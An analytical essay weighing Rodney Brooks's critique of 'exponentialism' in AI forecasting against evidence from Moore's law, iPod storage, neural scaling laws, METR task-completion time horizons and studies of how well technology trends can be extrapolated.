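# Rodney Brooks on "exponentialism" in AI forecasting

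## Brooks's argument and his two main examples

Exponentialism is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's name for the forecasting mistake of assuming that a quantity which has kept doubling will go on doubling, or that a process doubles at all, without asking what causes the doubling. Brooks ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded two robot companies, iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics. In a blog essay in September 2017, he described exponentialism as one of seven mistakes that he thought lay behind wild predictions about AI, both hopeful and fearful (Brooks, 2017). He published a shorter version in *MIT Technology Review* on 6 October 2017. Since 2018 he has also published his own predictions, with dates attached, and scored them every January.

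The seven errors are overestimating a technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run; treating future technology as magic, with no limits; inferring general competence from a single performance; reading too much into words such as "learn", which mean something much narrower for machines than for people; exponentialism; imagining, as Hollywood does, a world that stays the same apart from one invention; and overestimating how quickly new technology comes into everyday use.

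### Exponential growth and the mistake about it

In *The End of Moore's Law*, a blog post from February 2017, Brooks used "exponential" in its strict mathematical sense, in which growth is exponential only if the ratio between two measurements is the same whenever they are taken the same time apart. Newspapers often use the word to mean just "fast", which Brooks said "makes me cranky".

The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double. If the quantity starts at N(0) and has doubling time T, its size at time t is N(0) × 2^(t/T), and over any period of length d it grows by the factor 2^(d/T), no matter when the period begins. Whether growth is exponential does not depend on its speed. Money at 2 per cent compound interest grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 35 years, while a teenager's growth spurt is not exponential.

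Many things that seem to grow exponentially are really on an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is r × (1 − N/K), where N is the current quantity, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99 per cent of its initial rate, and at 10 per cent of the ceiling, it grows at 90 per cent. The inflection point comes halfway to the ceiling, after which each year adds less than the year before. Brooks's example is the number of people on Facebook or Twitter, which has to level off because the number of humans is finite.

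Two of the other errors are easy to mistake for exponentialism. One is to infer from a program's performance on one task that it can do related tasks, which doesn't involve extrapolating a trend. A person who sees a program label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park" may assume that it also knows how far a Frisbee flies or whether one can eat it, since a human who wrote that label would know. The other error is to overestimate how quickly people adopt new technology. Brooks mentions the B-52 bombers that the US Air Force still flies, the last of which was built in 1963, and brand-new factories whose control systems imitate the electromechanical relays that engineers began replacing in 1968. A forecaster could be right that some AI ability doubles every year and still be wrong by decades about when a factory will use it.

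Brooks tags each error with the kinds of prediction it damages most: general AI, the Singularity, machines whose goals differ from ours, and machines that actively hate us. Exponentialism gets one tag for general AI and a string of tags, ending in an ellipsis, for the Singularity. The Singularity is the idea that AI will one day do AI research better than people can, and will then improve itself beyond anything we can foresee. In Brooks's account, the idea comes with "an unending Moore's law" to keep computers getting faster. This is consistent with *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the manifesto in which Kurzweil (2001), the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the idea, described the Singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". Unlike most forecasts, this one depends almost entirely on the exponential trend continuing.

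Brooks also objects that having plenty of computing power is not the same as having a program that can do AI research. In 2017 he could support this by pointing out that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That is no longer true, but the distinction between faster hardware and better programs still holds.

He then gives three ways in which an argument from exponential growth can fail:

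- (a) the process reaches a physical limit;
- (b) buyers have had enough, and nobody will pay for the next doubling;
- (c) the process was never exponential.

### Moore's law and the last grain of sand

Moore's law is Brooks's example of a physical limit. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, published a graph of the number of components on one integrated circuit. Its four real data points were 8 components in 1962, 16 in 1963, 32 in 1964 and 64 in 1965. Moore extended the line through ten more doublings, to about 65,000 components by 1975, and he turned out to be right. The doubling time later lengthened to slightly over two years, but Brooks reckons the doubling lasted half a century.

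Very few things behave like this, and Brooks explains why chips did. A chip uses yes-or-no signals, so each circuit element only has to detect whether the element before it has a voltage. The size of the voltage does not matter as long as the two states stay easy to tell apart. He compares this to asking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. Removing half the grains still leaves a pile, so the answer is still yes, and the pile can be halved again and again. A milk carton cannot be shrunk this way and still do its job, because half the carton holds half the milk. Moore left energy storage out of his forecast for much the same reason.

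Geometry also helps because components lie flat on the silicon. Shrinking each side of a component to 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of its former length fits twice as many into the same area. Manufacturers therefore needed to improve precision by only 29 per cent for each doubling. Over 25 doublings, the equipment has to work at a scale 5,793 times finer to fit 33,554,432 times as many components on the chip.

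Chip features can't keep halving in size forever. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had features 10 micrometres across. In early 2017 the industry was about to ship chips it described as 10 nanometres, a thousandth of that. Brooks calculated that a 5-nanometre feature would be only about 20 silicon atoms wide. Quantum effects dominate much below that size, so he concluded that Moore's law was finished.

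Brooks's figure of 20 atoms is too low, so transistors had more room to shrink than he thought. Chipmakers' nanometre figures stopped being measurements years ago and are now closer to model names. Laptop Mag's *Moore's law isn't dead* puts the gate length of a transistor on a "3 nm" chip at 16 to 18 nanometres, or 64 to 72 atoms at Brooks's rate of four atoms per nanometre.

Transistors have still shrunk much more slowly since then. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported an industry forecast that making transistors smaller would no longer be economical by 2021. That forecast was too pessimistic, and density kept rising quickly at first. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads in advanced chip manufacturing, claimed that its 5 nm process had between 1.7 and 1.84 times the logic density of its 7 nm one, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*.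 Progress then slowed sharply. Apple's M1, a 5 nm chip, went on sale in late 2020, and five years later the densest chips available were only about 35 per cent denser, by the estimate in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective by a forum writer who had been fairly optimistic in 2021. Doubling every two years would have made them more than five times as dense, though the comparison is a little harsh because the M1 was ahead of the trend. On-chip memory improved even less. In TSMC's revised 3 nm process, the memory cell was the same size as at 5 nm.

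The industry doesn't expect the old pace to return either. TSMC advertised its 2 nm process, in a conference text that SemiWiki reproduced, as having a little over 1.15 times the chip density of its 3 nm process. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes the plans of imec, the Belgian research centre where chipmakers develop future processes together. New generations now arrive about every three years. The spacing between neighbouring gates, about 48 nanometres today, falls to 42 around 2030 and then stays there for years. Further gains have to come from shortening the standard circuit blocks and stacking transistors on top of each other.

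Multiplying imec's gate spacing by its block height gives a rough measure of the area a piece of logic takes up. By that measure, density rises about 3.2 times between now and 2038, doubling roughly every seven years. Moore's two-year doubling would give a factor of 64 over the same period. Tom's Hardware takes the roadmap as proof that "Moore's Law is still here", but on any definition that includes the rate, Brooks was right that the law was ending, though he was a few years early.

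Brooks was less right about the cause. Hutcheson (2025), an industry analyst who had championed Moore's law for 40 years, pronounced it dead in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* because the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. Smaller transistors are still physically possible and customers want them, but shrinking transistors no longer makes each one cheaper. This doesn't obviously fit any of Brooks's three ways of failing, and it may be the most common way for a technology to slow down.

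### The Kurzweil–Jurvetson chart

In 2017 many people denied that exponential growth in computing had ended, and many of them cited a chart compiled by Kurzweil. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Brooks's company Rethink Robotics, kept it up to date. The chart plots calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar for the leading machines since about 1900, on a logarithmic scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line continued after improvement in ordinary processors had begun to slow, because the newest machines on the chart were graphics chips (GPUs), which perform many simple multiplications and additions at once.

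Brooks granted that the growth was exponential but objected that "exactly what is being measured has changed", which he called "a bit of a sleight of hand". GPUs are excellent at the arithmetic of neural networks but don't help with many other programs, so a line that runs from ordinary processors to GPUs joins two different quantities. Brooks identified two GPUs on the chart and took the unlabelled points just before them for ordinary multicore processors, but Jurvetson (2016), in *Moore's Law over 120 Years*, describes the latest seven points as GPUs, all from Nvidia. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years*, Jurvetson (2024) shows the line later moving from GPUs to chips designed only for neural networks.

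Kurzweil had answered the objection 16 years before Brooks made it. He too expected Moore's law to end, "no later than the year 2019", when transistors would be a few atoms wide, so the two men hardly differ on that narrow question. But Kurzweil saw the integrated circuit as only the fifth technology behind the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Whenever one technology ran out, another took over. He therefore argued for tracking speed per unit of cost, which reflects every kind of ingenuity and not just smaller parts. Jurvetson makes the same point in commercial terms, saying that customers buy computation and only chip engineers care about transistors.

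The record since 2017 mostly favours Kurzweil here. In November 2017, *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (Grace 2017) checked the usual assumption that hardware keeps getting cheaper and found slow progress, but progress then picked up for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which implies nearly the same doubling time over nine years. Lower-precision arithmetic alone does not raise these figures, because Epoch AI weights each operation by the number of bits it handles. However, the figures rely on the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, and growth was uneven, at 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then close to a doubling each year as a new generation of chips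 arrived.

Kurzweil's stronger claim has held up poorly. In 2001 he said that speed per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was getting shorter. A quarter of a century later, the doubling time is 1.7 years, even on specialised hardware, so growth is exponential but has not accelerated as he claimed.

The best measure depends on what one wants to forecast. For AI it is surely computation per dollar, since neural networks consist largely of the arithmetic that GPUs do well, as Brooks himself pointed out. His objection still applies to anyone who reads the chart as a forecast for computers in general. It also applies to Jurvetson's advice to assume another 20 years of the trend, which rests on little more than the 128 years it has already lasted. Kurzweil is more careful in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), where he allows extending such a trend only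 if the technologies to support it are available and "will not saturate". That condition is consistent with Brooks's view, and the remaining question between them is whether anyone can name the next technology in time. One candidate is stacking circuits in three dimensions. When a commenter raised it under his February post, Brooks liked the idea ("Every time you can add a dimension to something you win super big") but doubted that anyone could get the heat out. Imec's roadmap now relies on stacking, and heat is still among its main problems.

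### The iPod that stopped growing

Brooks's example of saturated demand is a forecast he used to make himself. In the 2000s he ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and had to find money for more than 90 research groups. He was fond of doubling curves and wrote a magazine column about them in 2004. To show sponsors how fast technology was improving, he listed how much storage about $400 would buy in an iPod music player. It doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes (GB) in 2003 to 160 GB in 2007. He then extended the trend into the future and asked what people would do with all that memory in their pockets.

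Ten more doublings from the iPod's 160 GB in 2007 would have brought it to 163,840 GB (Brooks rounds this to 160,000) by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256 GB, 1/640 of the projected amount, and cost well over $400. The best iPod had 128 GB, less than the 2007 model. Brooks argues that growth stopped because customers no longer asked for more storage once the device could hold any reasonable person's entire music collection.

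The table is too regular. Brooks half admits this with a joke about Gregor Mendel, whose pea counts statisticians have long thought suspiciously perfect. Apple's US launch prices form a less regular series.

| Year | Brooks's figure (GB) | Apple's model nearest $400 (GB) | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 | 20 | $399 |
| 2004 | 20 | 40 | $399 |
| 2005 | 40 | 60 | $399 |
| 2006 | 80 | 80 | $349 |
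| 2007 | 160 | 160 | $349 |

From 2003 to 2006 the real capacities rose linearly, by 20 GB a year, and only the jump in 2007 makes the whole series look exponential. The series fails Brooks's own strict test for exponential growth, because its yearly ratios are 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 2. The extrapolation fails even at the true average rate, an eightfold rise in four years. At that rate, the 2017 device would have had about 29,000 GB, more than a hundred times the capacity of the one Apple sold.

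It is less clear whether a lack of demand alone ended the trend. The big iPods stored music on a small spinning disk, while the iPhone uses flash memory, which is sturdier but cost far more per gigabyte. The comparison therefore spans a change of technology, which is what Brooks objects to in the Kurzweil–Jurvetson chart. Streaming also gave people a reason not to carry a music library. Demand for storage later returned, largely for photographs and video. Apple offered 1,000 GB in an iPhone in 2021 and 2,000 GB in September 2025, the latter for $1,999. That is about eight times the 2017 maximum, or one doubling every two years and eight months, but still only about an eightieth of the capacity that the earlier trend projected for 2017.

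The remaining possibility, (c), is that the process was never exponential. Brooks puts progress in AI in this category because he sees nothing in it equivalent to the repeated halving in a chip.

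## Whether AI progress is exponential

By 2017 deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, had produced a sudden improvement in AI, and many people expected further improvements "of equal multiplying effect on a regular basis". Brooks gave four reasons to doubt this:

- deep learning was thirty years in the making;
- nobody predicted it;
- it was "an isolated event";
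- AI has no physical process behind it like the repeated halving in chips.

More isolated events might follow, he allowed, but no "law" fixes how often.

The thirty-year delay did happen, and Brooks (2026) describes it in more detail in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Researchers had the basic artificial neuron by 1960. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima described a network that could recognise a shape anywhere in an image, and by about 1982 others had worked out backpropagation, which trains a network by passing its errors backwards through the layers. It took another thirty years before networks of around 12 layers beat most other approaches to computer vision. But how long a technology takes to start working is weak evidence of how it will improve afterwards. Brooks also now describes those thirty years as "slow but steady progress", which fits poorly with an isolated event.

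A few research groups kept working on neural networks through decades of neglect because they expected them to succeed, so it is also too strong to say that nobody saw deep learning coming. Even if its start was a surprise, the progress that followed can be predictable. The argument therefore rests mostly on the other two reasons. If deep learning was an isolated event, AI should have jumped once and then slowed until the next jump. If nothing regular drives the field, there should be no stable relation between what developers put in and what they get out.

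Brooks later applied the argument to large language models (LLMs), the deep learning systems, trained on very large amounts of text, that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. He did so in a June 2024 interview for TechCrunch's *MIT robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks thinks people are vastly overestimating generative AI*. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that people wrongly reason that if version 4 is this good, they can "imagine what ChatGPT 5, 6 and 7 will be like". Brooks gave the iPod as a counterexample.

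In January 2026 Brooks wrote, "More training doesn't make things better necessarily. Boxing things in does." By boxing in he means surrounding a model with checks and limits. He had once asked ChatGPT how to move a compiler to Apple's new chips, and it gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. He thinks specialised coding assistants have since made "real progress". But much of that progress came from more training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for success. This doesn't refute Brooks's remark outright, because he wrote "necessarily", but his best example of improvement counts against it.

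### Scaling laws

Researchers did find a law of sorts, two and a half years after Brooks's essay. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next piece of text. With a sensible choice of model size, the error L depended on training compute C, the total number of calculations used in training, through a simple formula:

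L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected the recipe. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla beat one four times its size that had cost about the same compute but had seen only about a fifth as much text. They also fitted a new formula, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of pieces of text:

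L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor because even a perfect model could not predict text exactly. By this formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the total error by less than 4 per cent, from about 1.94 to 1.86. The part of the error above the floor would fall by about 29 per cent.

Developers have since found other ways to improve models, including reinforcement learning, so neither formula is a complete guide to progress today. Still, they are strong evidence that AI progress has some regularity forecasters can use.

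However, neither formula includes time. Moore's law relates progress to years, while a scaling law relates it to compute, through a power law rather than an exponential. A scaling law gives steady yearly progress only if compute grows exponentially. If compute grows fivefold each year, the error falls by about 8 per cent a year under the 2020 formula. If developers instead add the same amount of compute each year, going from one year's worth to two cuts the error by 3.4 per cent, but going from ten to eleven cuts it by only 0.5 per cent.

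So far, compute has grown exponentially. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the largest language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, doubling every five months or slightly longer. Cheaper computation explains only a small part of this growth. If chips give 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, as Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, the remaining factor of about 3.4 must come from bigger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips.

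This partly supports Brooks, because the regularity of AI progress depends on companies spending several times more each year, and no physical process guarantees that they will. But Moore's law also depended on companies paying for each new generation of factories, even though physics allowed chip features to keep halving.

AI may also be starting to speed up its own progress. Newsroom America mentions a study from early November 2026 which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The study is heavily redacted, so the published evidence is thin. If the finding is right, though, better AI leads to faster improvement in AI, and that kind of feedback can sustain exponential growth.

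### Time horizons

A fall of 11 per cent in prediction error doesn't show whether a model can fix a bug, so METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures models by how long their tasks take humans. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks the horizon at 80 per cent success.

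Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure that METR used until May 2026. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and paid professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of tasks METR had no usable measurement and took an expert's figure instead. Each AI then attempted the tasks several times, and a program scored the results. For each AI, METR fitted a curve relating the chance of success p to the human time t:

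log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The number a reflects how capable the AI is, and b reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). The calculation doesn't use release dates, and the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially from year to year.

They have grown at something like that rate all the same. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

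| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

One of the eight-hour tasks was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on self-contained tasks that would take a programmer 12 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it could replace an employee for a day and a half.

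METR's first paper on AI time horizons, in March 2025, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that have checkable answers. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, while doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold.

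Two measurements give a rough check on the fitted doubling time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The fitted figure can differ because it uses many models and their actual release dates, while the rough estimate uses two publication dates and is more sensitive to error in either measurement. METR also changed the tasks in between. If the last measurement were 47 hours instead of 27, the rough estimate would match the fitted 3.6 months. METR's uncertainty about long horizons has been larger than that difference, with an interval for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran from 5 to 66 hours.

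This record looks like continuous progress rather than a series of isolated events. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing plausible arguments for a sudden jump, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress that year was somewhat faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days, but without "any very large jumps".

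Extrapolation has also worked fairly well, at least over short periods. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case progress accelerated. By March, she thought the forecast was much too low because of Claude Opus 4.6. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

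Brooks's warning about versions 5, 6 and 7 now looks wrong. GPT-5's horizon was 45 times as long as GPT-4's, a bigger increase than the eightfold one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the best public models now have horizons about 400 times as long as GPT-4's. Lee reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test covering subjects from chemistry to law, also rose from 13.4 per cent in early 2025 to 44.7 per cent by April 2026.

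A doubling time that falls from seven months to 3.6 months means growth is faster than exponential, so the series fails Brooks's test of equal ratios. But some of the acceleration may come from the tests. METR (2026) found the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Epoch AI found acceleration on several measures, but all of them focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

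### How far to trust the horizons

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs in October 2026. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all the AIs. Their fuller model also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed related tasks to be harder or easier as a group.

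The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, which means that half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than two-minute ones. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. The new curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian computed, and most of the gain was among AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

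This affects the GPT-4 generation most. Part of the 45-fold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was easy to achieve because it began at four minutes, inside the flat region. The recent rise from one hour to 27 hours lies outside it. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself, but they see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than those now available.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human completion times affect the trend. METR treats these times as exact, although different people take very different times over the same task. Allowing for a systematic error of that size moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. An error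 that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not affect the doubling time, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. An error that grows with task length would not cancel, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers.

The bigger doubt is whether results on these tasks carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, inferred from a general index of benchmark scores, with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

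Progress can be fast even when the gap is large. If real-world horizons were always 33 times shorter but also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach any given length about 18 months later. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This evidence covers only four months at one company. Naam also addresses the objection that some tasks are impossible, which complicates the comparison. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, a model would need to complete 94 per cent of the others to score 80 per cent overall.

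METR's own November tests, which included work that requires judgment, point to a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Brooks's complaint that people infer too much competence from one performance is stronger here than his complaint about exponentials.

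### The choice of axis

A more basic difficulty with calling AI progress exponential is that AI capability has no unit like the number of components on a chip, which can be counted and has a definite double. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how capability is measured.

Whether AI progress looks exponential depends on how it is measured, as Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis shows. Their model gives each AI an ability score based on its odds of success across tasks. After a simple rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly. Each time the horizon doubles, the ability score rises by about the same amount. So the same AIs, taking the same tests, improve exponentially when measured in hours and linearly when measured by ability score. Measured by prediction error, progress would be a fall of a few per cent a year.

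Brooks gives his own example in the 2026 scorecard. The largest number factored on a digital quantum computer was 4 bits long in 2001 and 35 bits by late 2024. He counts 31 doublings in the size of the number and calls the progress "quite exponential". Cryptographers describe the problem in bits, and by that measure the number grew by 31 bits in 23 years, a little over one bit a year.

One reason to measure AI progress in hours is that employers pay for hours, so a model that can do longer tasks is worth more. But human working time may itself rise exponentially with difficulty, since a problem slightly beyond someone's ability can take that person many times as long as one slightly within it. If so, a steady rise in AI ability would produce exponentially growing horizons. By Cotra's figures, the horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two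 and a half months later. Treating hours as a direct measure of capability would have the odd implication that this single update added more capability than the entire previous history of AI.

I don't expect many people to accept that, which is a good reason to say that time horizons, rather than "AI capability", are growing exponentially. But Brooks's denial, like the claim he was denying, has to specify a measure. Since 2019, AI has had repeated gains of at least "equal multiplying effect" when measured in hours, but the same models show additive gains when measured by ability score. Neither measure supports his picture of isolated events, because progress looks regular on both.

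## Whether anyone can tell when a trend will stop

Regular progress can still end, and neither Brooks nor his critics believe that any exponential lasts forever. That agreement is of little use to a forecaster, because a trend that will stop next year can look the same today as one that will stop in thirty years, and the two call for very different plans.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

The logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, makes the difficulty easy to see. If a quantity starts at N₀, has a ceiling K and begins growing at rate r, its size at time t is

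N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

Suppose the quantity starts at 1 and begins by doubling every year, which makes r about 0.69.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |

After four years, the two S-curves differ by only 1.5 per cent, although one has a ceiling a thousand times higher than the other's. Few measurements of technology are accurate enough to detect such a small difference.

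Waiting for the inflection point helps less than one might hope. At that point an S-curve has reached half its ceiling, while a pure exponential would have reached about the full ceiling, so the two differ only by a factor of about two. METR's estimates of the longest time horizons are uncertain by much more than that, so AI could pass the inflection point without any single measurement showing it.

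Someone who knows the ceiling from other evidence can predict much better when the trend will stop. In the example, raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 1,000,000 moves the inflection point only from about year 10 to about year 20. Each doubling of the ceiling delays the inflection point by one doubling time, so a tenfold error in the ceiling shifts the date by only 3.3 doubling times.

### Two forecasts from 2004

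Brooks once made this kind of extrapolation himself. In *The Other Exponentials* (2004), a column for *MIT Technology Review*, he projected several trends and gave figures and dates for two of them that anyone can now check.

Brooks once projected how much storage an iPod would have. A $400 model held 10 GB in 2003 and 20 GB in early 2004. From that single doubling, he projected twenty more and calculated that, if "this annual doubling holds up", a pocket device would hold 20 petabytes, or 20 million GB, within 20 years. A teenager could then probably carry every film ever made. In 2024 the largest iPhone held 1,000 GB and cost far more than $400, so the projected capacity was too high by a factor of about 20,000.

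Brooks had already mentioned both likely reasons for the shortfall in his 2004 column. He noted that an iPod could hold an average listener's entire music collection, the limit he blamed in 2017, but he expected collections to grow along with the storage. He also expected faster wireless networks to give people "always-connected broadband lives", and a permanent connection makes streaming possible. His less numerical forecasts did better. He expected CD drives to disappear from personal computers, and they largely have.

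The other projection was for the cost of reading a human genome. Reading one base pair, a single letter of DNA, cost $10 in 1990, and Brooks expected it to cost a penny by 2005. The same thousandfold fall over the next 15 years would bring the price of reading all 3.2 billion base pairs to $32,000 by 2020.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the actual cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's data, lists the cost of a genome as about $95 million in September 2001 and around $500 by 2022. At Brooks's rate, the cost would have fallen only to about $12,700 by 2022, some 25 times the actual figure. The institute's figures exclude the cost of analysing the data afterwards, but presumably so did Brooks's price per base pair.

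The cost of DNA sequencing also departed from a smooth exponential. It began to fall much faster in January 2008, when the sequencing centres switched from the older Sanger method to a new generation of machines. Nobody could have predicted that switch from the prices of the 1990s, or the end of the iPod's growth from its first two models.

### How extrapolation did on 53 technologies

Two cases prove little, but in *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran the same experiment on a large scale. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they chose a past date, calculated the average rate of decline from the six most recent yearly costs at that point, and extended it by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the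 actual costs.

They modelled the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a drift. Each year it falls by the technology's usual amount, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is then roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from estimating the rate of decline wrongly, and it dominates over long periods. With five yearly changes, the expression is 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the expression, so it is about nine times as large after 20 years as after one. Since these are errors in logarithms, a forecast that is typically 10 per cent out after one year would be out by a factor of about 2.4 after twenty.

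The real errors grew in almost this way. Squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Trends sometimes broke, but not badly or often enough to make forecasting useless. Longer histories also helped, which counts against the iPod projection in particular. By the formula, a 20-year forecast based on one yearly change has a typical error about three times as large as one based on sixteen yearly changes.

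Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts up to 11 years ahead were not detectably biased toward predicting too much or too little progress. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though they had less data. Brooks would expect this, but the effect is small and appears only over periods longer than most AI forecasts cover.

Their method makes extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. They used the full history to decide which technologies were improving, but a forecaster working at the time can't discard a trend because it later fails. How well the result applies to AI is also uncertain. Technologies that improved faster did so more erratically, and the fastest in the data was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months. METR's time horizons have been doubling more than twice as fast.

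### An S-curve for AI

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's own data in their paper *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had reported that such a curve would put the inflection point far in the future, but theirs put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

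A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) lists METR's estimates of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, two leading models released shortly before and after the inflection point. The fitted curve should therefore flatten at roughly three to four hours.

AI had already passed that level. By Cotra's account, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record in mid-January with a horizon of about five hours, but it was not among the 15 models. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the low end of the interval for its horizon, 5.3 hours, was above the implied ceiling. By November the longest horizon was 27 hours.

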